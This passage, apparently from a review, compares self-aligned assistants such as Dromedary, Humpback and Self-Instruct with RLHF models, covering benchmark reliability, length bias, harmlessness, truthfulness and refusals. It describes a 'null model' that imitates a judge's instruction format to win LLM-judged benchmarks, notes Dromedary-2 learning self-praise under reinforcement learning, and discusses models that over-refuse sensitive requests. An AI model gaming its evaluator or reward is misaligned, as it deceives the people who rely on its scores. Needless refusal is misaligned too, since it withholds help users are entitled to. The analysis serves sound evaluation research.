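These projects arguably reduce the human work needed to add each behavior. To stop Dromedary-2 from praising its own answers, for example, Sun and colleagues wrote one sentence instead of collecting new comparisons. The borrowed data doesn't cancel this advantage, since reusing public datasets takes almost no additional human work.

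Dromedary-2 still used less human input than Llama 2 Chat when its borrowed preferences are counted. It borrowed 320,000, less than a quarter of the 1.4 million new preferences that Meta collected for Llama 2 Chat, and Meta's reward models used public preference data as well. Meta also used 27,540 human demonstrations, compared with Dromedary-2's seven answers.

On a less favorable reading, some of the reduction comes from relabeling supervision that other people had already provided. Sun and colleagues object that Alpaca and Vicuna indirectly depend on the human feedback behind OpenAI's models, and they criticize earlier work on AI feedback for starting from models that had already gone through RLHF. By the same standard, Dromedary-2 depends on the human choices its reward model learned from. The dependence is less direct, because those choices concern other models' answers, but they still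 help determine which of Dromedary-2's answers get a high reward.

Which reading matters more depends on the question. A team deciding how to build an assistant today needs to know how much human input it would have to add to the available data, and these methods greatly reduce that amount. But Sun and colleagues ask whether AI feedback can "fully replace" human feedback when starting from a base model. For that question, human preferences count even if someone else collected them. Self-Instruct and the first Dromedary are better evidence on this question because neither was trained on human comparisons.

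### What a clean test would need

A clean test would start from a base model whose developers had kept instruction data out of pretraining and mid-training. The researchers would record everything people wrote or judged, and how long it took. The record should include abandoned drafts of principles and the time spent reading failed outputs, since the final prompt doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

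For Dromedary-2, the most informative experiment would be to train one reward model only on the self-generated labels and another only on the borrowed preferences, then use each to train a copy of the same starting model. Sun and colleagues already had the second reward model and measured its accuracy, but they report no assistant trained with it. If the self-generated labels alone produced an assistant about as good as Dromedary-2, the claim to have replaced human feedback would be much stronger. Another version could replace the ShareGPT prompts with ones written by the base model, to measure how much the real requests contributed.

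To measure how much the volunteers' rankings added to Humpback, researchers could compare the top-ranked seeds with randomly chosen Open Assistant answers. They could also write new seeds themselves and record the hours, so that the estimate of human work no longer depended on an existing project.

Every pipeline also needs a control that uses the same amount of human labor. If the researchers spent 100 hours on principles, filters and debugging, another team should get 100 hours to write good answers and train the same base model on them. LIMA's results with 1,000 examples suggest this would be a strong baseline. People from neither team should evaluate both assistants on prompts that neither team had seen.

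Another team should apply the finished recipe to a different base model without changing the rules. If it works, people mostly had to write and debug those rules only once. If the new model learns other ways to earn a high reward, people will have to read its outputs and write new rules.

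## How helpful the resulting assistants are, and how far the comparisons can be trusted

Each pipeline has its own base model, baseline and test questions, so one cannot simply rank the pipelines by their published scores. The best common test is *How Far Can Camels Go?*, in which Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA on 12 instruction datasets, one at a time. The original Self-Instruct data ranked near the bottom. That result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, but the more favorable results in the original papers also have weaknesses.

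### Twelve datasets on one base model

The researchers put all 12 datasets into the same chat format and used the same training settings, with two passes over each dataset. They tested the models on knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics, hard reasoning tasks, questions in 11 languages and programming. They also used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003. The table shows some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The programming score is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of ten attempts.

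| Training data for LLaMA 13B | Who wrote the answers | Average answer, tokens | MMLU | Programming | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3% | 28.6% | – |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 30.4% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 24 | 46.4% | 23.9% | 8.4% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0% | 29.9% | 21.9% |
| Alpaca with new answers | GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9% | 36.6% | 63.1% |
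| FLAN V2 | Existing research datasets | 31 | 50.6% | 16.8% | 3.2% |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 91 | 45.6% | 31.0% | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 213 | 43.3% | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | Mostly ChatGPT | 358 | 49.3% | 34.1% | 70.5% |

Self-Instruct lowered all five capability scores and was the only one of the 12 datasets to lower MMLU. The MMLU loss was about as large when the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt (32.1%, compared with 46.4% for LLaMA without fine-tuning), so answer format doesn't fully explain it. Self-Instruct also has more than twice as many examples as Open Assistant, so dataset size doesn't explain the loss either.

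The win rates and the capability scores often rank the models differently. Training on FLAN V2 gave the best MMLU score and the worst win rate. A dataset of step-by-step reasoning raised the mathematics score from 14.5% to 40.0%, but the model trained on it won only 6.0% of its comparisons. Combining Open Assistant with three other human-written datasets raised the average over all six tests from 36.9 to 39.2 but lowered the win rate from 58.1% to 35.0%.

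### Why the Self-Instruct data did badly

Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest that the Self-Instruct data is poor because GPT-3, a base model, is a weaker generator than the models behind the other machine-written datasets. A weaker generator could plausibly explain the drop in capabilities, but the error rate alone can't. Unnatural Instructions has about the same share of fully correct examples, yet training on it raised MMLU scores by 4 points, while training on Self-Instruct lowered them by 12. The kinds of task may matter more. Unnatural Instructions was generated from SuperNI seed examples, and training on SuperNI itself raised the MMLU score to 49.7%. Self-Instruct also has classification tasks with unbalanced labels, which could teach a model to favor certain answers.

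The 5.0% win rate is even harder to explain by a weak generator alone, because FLAN V2 and SuperNI, whose answers don't come from GPT-3, did worse (3.2% and 4.2%). These datasets all have short answers, and GPT-4 was comparing the resulting models' outputs with those of text-davinci-003, which tends to write more.

LLaMA was also trained on data that GPT-3 wrote. GPT-3 had trained on its own errors, but LLaMA learned another model's, some of which probably replaced answers it would have got right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the 2022 dataset is a bad choice for training LLaMA, but it doesn't test whether LLaMA could improve by applying Self-Instruct to itself. Testing that would require LLaMA 13B to generate its own examples from the same 175 seeds and then be trained on them with the same settings.

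A model can also give acceptable answers and still lose nearly every comparison, so the 5.0% doesn't mean that 95% of the answers were bad. The Self-Instruct paper, by Wang, Kordi and colleagues, includes an example in which GPT-3, trained on data it had generated, was asked for the pros and cons of remote working. It listed two of each, in one sentence apiece, and a human rater gave the answer the top rating. A judge comparing it with a longer list would probably have preferred the longer one.

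Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data. Eighteen researchers and students rated answers to 332 instructions as acceptable or not. A 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human-written mixture seemed to give acceptable answers more often than a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture that included GPT outputs. But on AlpacaEval, the smaller model had the higher win rate, 48.6% to 43.4%.

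### The baseline and the raters in Self-Instruct

Self-Instruct's best-known claim is that it brought GPT-3 within 5 points of text-davinci-001, the weakest of the three InstructGPT models in the human evaluation. Wang, Kordi and colleagues say they chose text-davinci-001 because its training was closest to their own method. They left the later models out of the SuperNI test because they had probably been trained on the test questions.

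This choice of baseline is fair for testing whether self-written examples can replace human-written ones, but it provides little evidence about replacing human feedback. For that, text-davinci-003 is the better comparison, and the gap there was 24 points. The two kinds of baseline can score very differently. In the SALMON paper, Sun and colleagues list MT-Bench scores of 2.7 for InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning alone and 6.4 for text-davinci-003.

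The two raters had also helped write the 252 test instructions. They rated the answers blind and in random order, so they couldn't knowingly favor one model. They did the rating themselves because crowd workers can't reliably judge a computer program or a translation from formal logic, which is a good reason. Their high agreement shows that they applied the same standards, but they had agreed on those standards beforehand, and other people might not share them. The published percentages come from only one rater. The other rater's results showed the same trends, but a different rater could noticeably change a gap as small as 5 points.

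The same authors and their labmates had written the seed tasks, so the seeds and the test may reflect the same ideas about what users want. AlpacaEval gives some evidence on this, because 252 of its 805 prompts come from that test. If writing both had given the Self-Instruct data a large advantage, it would probably have shown up there, but a model trained on the data won only 5.0% of comparisons.

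### The help that Dromedary received

Sun and colleagues tested the first Dromedary on the 80 Vicuna questions, with two worked conversations added to its prompt. For Alpaca, ChatGPT and Vicuna, they reused answers from the Vicuna project, so those models did not receive the same prompt. The worked conversations may account for part of Dromedary's success, since the URIAL experiments showed that a few examples can matter a great deal.

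The systems in the comparison with Alpaca also differ in both training method and base model. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data mixture, and the win rates were 23.5% for Pythia, 25.9% for OPT, 48.6% for LLaMA and 57.3% for Llama 2. Model size had a smaller effect. Going from 7 to 65 billion parameters raised the win rate from 62.4% to 73.6% with ShareGPT data and from 28.7% to 43.4% with the human-written mixture. Effects this large could hide a large difference between two training methods, or make one appear where there is none.

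The comparison used only 80 questions, so chance could also affect the results. If one model wins 60% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. GPT-4 also both wrote the questions and judged the answers. A fairer test would give every model the same examples or none, and use the same base model throughout.

### Prompts from the same source as the training data

Humpback's seed examples come from Open Assistant, and so do 188 (23%) of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. A model that learned from Open Assistant volunteers might do better on questions from the same community, even if it never saw those exact questions.

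This probably doesn't change the main results. In the 12-dataset comparison, the model trained on Open Assistant won 58.1% of all prompts, or about 468. Even if it had won all 188 prompts from its own source, it would have won 280 of the other 617, or 45%. Alpaca won only 176 prompts in total, so it can't have won more than 29% of those 617.

Guanaco still did 12 points worse than Humpback at 65 billion parameters, though it would have had the same advantage. The overlap matters more in the comparison with LIMA, which was trained on different data. If the overlap raised Humpback's win rate on the 188 prompts by 20 points, its overall win rate would rise by 4.7 points, which is less than its 21-point lead.

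Li and colleagues used a wider set of 1,130 prompts in their evaluations, including 300 from LIMA's test and 64 that they wrote themselves. Their human comparisons therefore depend less on any one source, though Open Assistant is also among their sources.

### Length

The most serious reason to doubt all the win rates is GPT-4's bias toward long answers. In the 12-dataset comparison, the only three datasets whose answers average more than 100 tokens are also the only three that gave a win rate above 50%. Across all 12, the rank correlation between answer length and win rate is about 0.8. For the trained models' own answers, Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rate and the average number of unique tokens per answer.

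A correlation this high doesn't prove that GPT-4 was rewarding length itself. Detailed answers are often more useful, and ShareGPT, the dataset with the longest answers, also has varied requests from real users. Wang, Ivison and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was scoring answers by token count alone.

Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly, by asking the same models for shorter or longer answers, which doesn't change what the models know. GPT-4 Turbo is AlpacaEval's later reference model, so with its normal prompt it scores 50% by definition. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, it beat its own normal answers 64.3% of the time. When they told it to be concise but still include everything necessary, it won 22.9% of the time.

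AlpacaEval's designers knew that it favored longer answers but did not correct for this, because people showed a similar preference in the data they analyzed. This became a problem when developers began to compete on the benchmark. A preference that roughly matches people's can become a poor guide once developers can raise their scores by making answers longer. Dromedary-2 is an obvious case, since its reinforcement learning included an explicit bonus for length, while Humpback learned from web passages that were longer on average than its seed answers.

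However, the same instruction to give more detail raised Alpaca 7B's win rate only from 2.6% to 2.9%. The LLaMA model trained on Self-Instruct data would therefore probably not have scored well even if it had been asked to write more.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a statistical model to GPT-4's judgments:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

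Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the reference model and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The three parts stand for the following:

- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\phi_m$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first.
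- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

They then set $\Delta$ to zero, which removes the length part, and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. Suppose the quality difference is −0.5, the length effect is 1, the tested model's answer is longer by $s$, and difficulty plays no role. The predicted win rate is $\sigma(-0.5 + 0.76)$, or 56%. Without the length part, it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%, so the tested model is weaker even though it appeared to win.

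A developer could try to cheat by truncating the answers that a model does badly on, so that the correction would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on the length coefficient $\phi_m$, which makes the fit attribute poor results to quality first.

The table shows how the instructions to be concise or detailed affected both versions of the win rate.

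| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

The correction works very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers narrows only from 15 points to 12. Dubois and colleagues emphasize that the variation relative to the models' average scores falls from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining variation may be justified, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

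The corrected ranking also agrees better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask their own questions and compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that is likely but not certain (p = 0.07). Arena users may also favor superficially appealing answers.

Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places after the length correction, while proprietary models, which often write shorter answers, gained places. An early GPT-4 model that averaged 1,140 characters per answer moved up 20 places. The papers on Self-Instruct, Humpback and both versions of Dromedary came out before this method, so none of them includes length-controlled scores. Their published averages aren't enough to calculate these scores, because the calculation needs the length of each answer and GPT-4's judgment of it.

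### Fooling the judge, and favoring familiar text

Controlling for length does not stop a reply from influencing the judge in other ways. Xiaosen Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed this with a "null model" that gives the same reply to every request. The reply imitates the format of the judge's instructions, so that the judge fails to identify where the answer begins and what it is supposed to compare. Although the reply is unrelated to any of the questions, the null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored 9.00 in the results that Sun and colleagues list.

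The attack shows that even an irrelevant answer can get a high score. Nobody has suggested that the bootstrapping projects used such an attack, and anyone reading the answers would notice it at once. But reinforcement learning can also produce milder, unintended tricks, such as Dromedary-2's self-praise.

GPT-4 may also be biased toward text that resembles its own. The 2026 work by Roytburg and colleagues is only partly reassuring, since some judges still favored their own answers to AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

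If GPT-4 has such a bias, it would mostly hurt the pipelines that start from base models. It would favor Alpaca with GPT-4's answers and Vicuna, which both learned from OpenAI assistants, over Humpback, which learned from volunteers and web pages. The 12-dataset comparison suggests the effect is limited, since the human-written Open Assistant data scored 58.1%, close to the 63.1% for Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's answers.

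### Two results against Llama 2 Chat

Humpback and Dromedary-2 both have versions built on Llama 2 70B, so they can be compared with Meta's Llama 2 Chat on the same base model. Li and colleagues report that Humpback does worse than Llama 2 Chat, while Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary-2 does better. The results conflict almost entirely because the two groups chose different tests.

| Test | Humpback | Dromedary-2 | Llama 2 Chat | ChatGPT |
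|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, against text-davinci-003 | 87.94% | 88.32% | 92.66% | 89.37% |
| MT-Bench | – | 7.37 | 6.88 | 7.94 |

Of the two tests, only AlpacaEval covers both Humpback and Dromedary-2. They score about the same on it, and both score below Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Out of 805 prompts, Llama 2 Chat lost to text-davinci-003 on about 59, Dromedary-2 on about 94 and Humpback on about 97. If the results are independent, the gap between Llama 2 Chat and each of the other two is roughly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

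But this version of AlpacaEval probably overrates Llama 2 Chat. It ranks Llama 2 Chat above ChatGPT, while MT-Bench scores it a full point lower. Llama 2 Chat is also an open model trained with RLHF, and that group fell the most places when Dubois and colleagues controlled for length. The reference model, text-davinci-003, was by then so easy to beat that all four models won about nine comparisons in ten, which leaves little room to tell good assistants apart.

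Dromedary-2's 0.49-point lead on MT-Bench is uncertain. The test has only 160 graded answers. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference would be close to 0.3, so the lead would be less than two standard errors. The length bonus could also account for some of it.

A likely reason the two tests disagree is that they contain different kinds of questions. MT-Bench has whole categories for mathematics and coding, while AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly everyday requests. MT-Bench also includes follow-up questions, which AlpacaEval doesn't, but they don't explain the disagreement, because Dromedary-2's lead on MT-Bench was larger on the first turn (0.73) than on the second (0.23).

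Tests with checkable answers support this explanation. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Dromedary-2 scored 66.3% when it reasoned step by step, compared with 57.7% for the base model and 52.2% for Llama 2 Chat. A judge's bias toward long answers can't have caused the gap between Dromedary-2 and Llama 2 Chat, but the gap may partly reflect damage from Meta's training, since Llama 2 Chat scored lower than the base model.

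Humpback's result suggests that 3,200 human examples and plenty of web text can bring a base model close to an RLHF assistant on ordinary requests. Dromedary-2 did equally well on those requests, and there is better evidence that it kept or improved its reasoning and coding. Neither paper includes a human comparison with Llama 2 Chat, so neither result shows whether people would find its assistant more or less helpful than that model.

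## Harmlessness and honesty compared with assistants trained on human feedback

An assistant can win most of its comparisons on AlpacaEval and still help with a crime or make up facts, so harmlessness and honesty need their own tests. Most of the evidence for the bootstrapped assistants comes from three benchmarks. HHH tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, TruthfulQA whether it repeats popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen whether it writes hateful text when given a prompt likely to elicit it.

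### Picking the better of two answers

Askell and colleagues wrote the HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) test. Each question contains a user's message and two possible replies. The model receives both replies and answers correctly if it assigns the better one the higher probability. The test has 58 questions on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness, 61 on honesty and 43 on other topics, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024).

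*AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) reprints a harmlessness question whose correct choice is "Sorry, I'm not interested in helping you with that." Honesty is harder to capture in this format. *MERA* (2024), a collection of Russian tests, includes an adapted version of HHH in which a user asks who the third president of Russia was. Both replies express uncertainty, but one correctly guesses Dmitry Medvedev and the other calls him the second president. The answer key marks the incorrect reply as better, probably because of a mistake in adapting the question.

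Sun and colleagues gave the original test to the first Dromedary and several other models, with these results:

| Category | LLaMA 65B | Alpaca 65B | Dromedary | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A single question is worth almost 2 points, so chance could explain a lot here. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% range is roughly

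$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The harmlessness ranges are 59–82% for LLaMA, 84–99% for Dromedary and 89–100% for ChatGPT. The honesty ranges overlap considerably, at 61–83% for LLaMA, 63–85% for Dromedary and 70–90% for ChatGPT.

Because all the models answered the same questions, two models can be compared more precisely by looking only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one. The published scores don't show which questions these were, but they do determine how many each model got right, which limits how many such questions there could be. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, from the most favorable overlap in correct answers to the least.

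| Comparison | Correct answers | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, Dromedary and LLaMA | 53 and 41 of 58 | 0.05% to 1.7% |
| Harmless, Dromedary and Alpaca | 53 and 44 of 58 | 0.4% to 6.4% |
| Harmless, ChatGPT and Dromedary | 55 and 53 of 58 | 50% to 73% |
| Honest, Dromedary and LLaMA | 45 and 44 of 61 | 100% |
| Honest, ChatGPT and Dromedary | 49 and 45 of 61 | 12.5% to 57% |

Dromedary's lead over LLaMA on harmlessness is therefore real, and its lead over Alpaca probably is. None of the other gaps is reliable. The test is too small to show whether Dromedary is as harmless as ChatGPT. If the two results are independent, ChatGPT's true lead could be as large as 13 points. *FinGPT* (2023) had the same problem with a Finnish version of HHH, on which all the differences between its models were within one standard deviation.

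HHH also tests whether a model can pick the better of two replies, not whether it would write a good reply itself. In later work on Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues found that the base model Llama 2 70B already scored 0.91 on harmlessness, the same as the finished Dromedary. Yet smaller Llama 2 base models wrote toxic text for 77% to 86% of the ToxiGen prompts that Wang, Ivison and colleagues gave them.

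### The verbose tax

Verbose cloning, the last stage of Self-Align, lowered Dromedary's overall HHH score from 0.85 to 0.83. Harmlessness and honesty didn't change, but the "other" category fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Sun and colleagues call this kind of loss a "verbose tax", after the "alignment tax", the ability a model loses when developers align it. They report losses on several multiple-choice tests, especially in ranking trustworthy answers.

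On HHH, the tax is four questions out of 221, and chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in eight. A loss that recurs across tests is more convincing, but the HHH result alone is weak evidence for the tax. Sun and colleagues don't know what causes the tax.

### Truthful answers and empty ones

TruthfulQA has about 800 questions in 38 categories, written to elicit popular falsehoods. In the generation task, the model answers in full sentences, and two classifiers trained for this task rate whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. Both ratings are necessary because a model that always declined to comment would never state anything false.

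The figures for the two Dromedary models come from their own papers. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 57% | 53% | 4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 59% | 1% |
| Dromedary before verbose cloning | 74% | 57% | 17% |
| Dromedary | 72% | 61% | 11% |
| Vicuna 13B | 84% | 84% | 0% |
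| ChatGPT | 81% | 80% | 1% |
| Dromedary-2 before PPO | 89% | 75% | 14% |
| Dromedary-2 | 98% | 84% | 14% |

Dromedary gave truthful answers 15 percentage points more often than LLaMA, but nearly half of that gain came from answers with little information in them. Its principles require it to admit ignorance, which is right for a question about tomorrow's weather but unhelpful for one about a well-known myth. Dromedary gave answers that were both truthful and informative 8 points more often than LLaMA, a gain too large to be chance on a test of this size. Its 2-point lead over text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, could be chance.

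On this task, verbose cloning reduced the share of uninformative answers from 17% to 11% with almost no loss of truthfulness, so the verbose tax seems to apply more to choosing answers than to writing them.

Dromedary-2 has the highest truthfulness score in the table, at 98%, but when answers must also be informative, it only ties with Vicuna 13B, a much smaller model trained on ChatGPT conversations. Dromedary-2 leads ChatGPT by 4 points, about twice the standard error. Meta reported 64% for Llama 2 Chat on the combined measure, 20 points below Dromedary-2, but Sun and colleagues warn that Meta may have used a different classifier.

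Differences in test setup can easily change scores by that much. LLaMA 65B scores 53% on the combined measure in the table above but 31% in the tests by Wang, Ivison and colleagues. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

TruthfulQA covers a narrow set of questions, so Dromedary-2's 98% doesn't mean that it is wrong only one time in fifty overall. Sun and colleagues list invented information and reasoning errors among the model's known problems.

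### A multiple-choice score above GPT-4's

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice task, in which a model picks the true answer from a list of usually two to seven options (*IterAlign*, 2024). Sun and colleagues report that the first Dromedary scored 69%, a record at the time, and conclude that it "significantly outperforms" GPT-4.

Sun and colleagues got this score by changing how the options are ranked. The usual method ranks them by the probability the model assigns to their wording. They instead showed Dromedary each option separately and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". This removes much of the test's difficulty, because under the usual method a popular misconception often gets a high probability for its familiar wording, even from a model that could classify it as false.

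The change is reasonable, because a model's judgment of a claim is arguably closer to what the test should measure. But the scores for the other models came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, so the comparison mixes two methods. Scoring plain LLaMA with the new method would show how much of the 69% came from Dromedary's training, and scoring GPT-4 the same way would show whether Dromedary was ahead of it.

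TruthfulQA scores depend on the prompt. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt containing some of the test's own examples raised scores much more than their prompt of 14 dialogues did. They took this as a sign that the weakness TruthfulQA exposes is not by itself a hard alignment problem.

### Toxic text after different kinds of instruction data

The 12-dataset study by Wang, Ivison and colleagues is again the fairest comparison of training data. They used only the ToxiGen prompts written to elicit hateful text, 500 for each targeted group, and had a classifier label the output. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

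| Training data for LLaMA 13B | Toxic output | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 26.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 89.3% | 22.4% |
| Dolly | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| Alpaca | 58.1% | 39.8% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Open Assistant | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| ShareGPT | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 1.2% | 56.7% |
| Four human-written datasets, including Open Assistant | 76.9% | 32.1% |
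| *ChatGPT, for comparison* | 27.7% | 75.2% |
| *GPT-4, for comparison* | 10.6% | 82.3% |

(The paper's summary table gives plain LLaMA's TruthfulQA score as 23.6%. That must be the 7B model's score, because the detailed results for the 13B model are 95.1% informative and 30.8% truthful, so at least 25.9% of its answers had to be both.)

Fine-tuning on Self-Instruct data made LLaMA worse on both tests. The increase in toxic output is far larger than sampling error, though the test conditions differed slightly. Plain LLaMA continued each hateful passage up to the next line break, whereas the fine-tuned models were explicitly asked to complete it. GPT-3 generated the data, so the result doesn't show how toxic GPT-3 itself became after training on it.

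Open Assistant data brought the rate of toxic text down to 5.2%, but this result is less reliable than it looks. With the same data, the 7B model wrote toxic text for 39.2% of prompts, including 8% of those about Asian people and 95% of those about Jewish people.

Mixing in other data could also undo the effect. The combination of four human-written datasets includes all of Open Assistant, which supplies about 14% of the examples, but the 13B model trained on this combination was nearly as toxic as plain LLaMA. A developer who adds cautious examples to a large set of ordinary tasks therefore can't assume that the model will be cautious.

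### Humpback's safety checks

Humpback's training could have diluted the influence of its seed data, since it took 3,200 seed answers from Open Assistant but learned from more than ten times as many web passages. Li and colleagues point out that neither source deliberately included examples of harmful requests with safe replies. When they tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, it tended to answer cautiously or refuse. Its answers were safer with the seed-data tag, which suggests that the caution came from Open Assistant's volunteers and that the tag helped to preserve it.

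"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" doesn't report how many of Humpback's answers were safe or unsafe. Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out a substantial failure rate, because a model that answers one sensitive prompt in ten unsafely still has about a 4% chance of answering 30 in a row safely. The paper also doesn't compare Humpback's replies with those of an RLHF assistant.

Li and colleagues also worried that web text might amplify social biases. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences about nine characteristics such as race and religion, to test how well Humpback detects biased statements. Humpback was right 60.3% of the time, while LLaMA was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. The improvement was largest for disability (from 45% to 80%), but accuracy on gender fell from 50% to 45%.

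Like HHH, this tests recognition, and Li and colleagues say the result doesn't mean Humpback is less likely to write something biased. But it is slight evidence against the worry that the web text left the model unable to recognize bias.

### Where the safety came from

On the whole, the assistants became safer when their training included guidance on harm or examples of responsible behavior. Dromedary was given a principle about discouraging illegal and harmful activity when it answered its prompts, and Humpback learned from volunteers who wrote as a responsible assistant would. Self-Instruct had neither, and its filters didn't screen for harm. Nearly all its examples show a request followed by an attempt to comply, so a model trained on them may well try to fulfill a request for hateful text too.

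Alpaca shows that a model trained on another model's responses doesn't automatically learn that model's caution. In samples that Sun and colleagues published, Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, refused to help someone get into another person's online accounts and advised against joining a white supremacist group. Alpaca explained how to do both, while Dromedary declined both requests and gave reasons. Alpaca's training requests were mostly ordinary tasks, which text-davinci-003 had little reason to refuse.

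These samples are hand-picked, but the ToxiGen results are consistent with them. The ToxiGen results also show that the quality of the answers matters, since replacing Alpaca's answers with GPT-4's for the same instructions reduced toxic output from 58.1% to 1.2%.

RLHF has the same limitation, since InstructGPT was trained with it and still followed harmful instructions. Constitutional AI is still the strongest evidence that written principles can replace human labels for harm.

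The pattern has exceptions. A dataset of step-by-step reasoning, with no obvious connection to safety, cut the 13B model's toxic output to 43.9%, and Unnatural Instructions cut it to 55.7%. This may be because models trained on worked solutions or very short answers stop continuing the prompt in its own style, which would lower the toxicity score without making the models better at recognizing harmful requests.

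### Refusing too much

Wang, Ivison and colleagues used only hateful prompts in their ToxiGen test, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible score, 0%. Models trained on GPT outputs produced less toxic text than ChatGPT and GPT-4 did. The researchers suspect that these models had learned to refuse anything remotely sensitive, while OpenAI's models balanced refusal with helpfulness. The low scores for Open Assistant and ShareGPT may therefore overstate those assistants' judgment.

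Sun and colleagues give a few examples of Dromedary's responses to sensitive questions that deserve an answer. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, an RLHF model from Anthropic replied that it could not respond, while Dromedary listed four causes, including drug policy and the criminalization of poverty.

Dromedary did much worse with "Can you trust Asians?", giving a cautiously worded reply that was neither harmless nor honest. It declined to give a definite answer, then listed irrelevant polling figures on how Americans view Asian people. It attributed one figure to "the 2019 General Social Survey", but that survey did not run in 2019. Text-davinci-003 advised judging each person by their own words and actions.

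Self-alignment can also make refusals more common, as it did in the *Step-On-Feet Tuning* rebuild of the Dromedary-2 pipeline. Sun and colleagues, however, say in their Dromedary-2 paper that their method reduces false refusals. To test this, they trained Llama 2 Chat with only the principles about helpfulness, leaving out those about safety. But the result they report is a slightly higher MT-Bench score, and MT-Bench has no questions designed to provoke a false refusal. The claim may be right, but supporting it would require refusal rates on harmless requests before and after training.

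### Steering one quality at a time

In the same work, Sun and colleagues tried to strengthen helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately. They skipped the usual fine-tuning and trained each version from the base model Llama 2 70B with 20 to 50 steps of reinforcement learning, using principles about only one of the three qualities. The table shows how many HHH questions each version got right, calculated from the published scores.

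| Category | Base model | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (58) | 53 | 51 | 54 | 53 | 55 |
| Helpful (59) | 53 | 54 | 51 | 54 | 54 |
| Honest (61) | 47 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 46 |
| Other (43) | 38 | 33 | 33 | 38 | 40 |

Each set of principles improved the quality it targeted, as Sun and colleagues had hoped, but only by one or two questions. They describe the gains in helpfulness and honesty as effective improvements, though chance could easily produce gains of this size. Even the largest change in the table, a loss of five questions in the "other" category, could be due to chance.

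The base model's high scores left little room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of control fails. Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among 64 answers to the request for a hacking forum, and that test shows more clearly that the principles change which answers it scores highest. Measuring the principles' effect on the trained assistant would require a harder test in which the assistant writes its own answers.

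Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons the harmless version still scored below ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. Both assistants had special safety training, and their developers may have used prompts written to provoke harmful answers, whereas this experiment used ordinary requests from ShareGPT.

### Deliberate attacks

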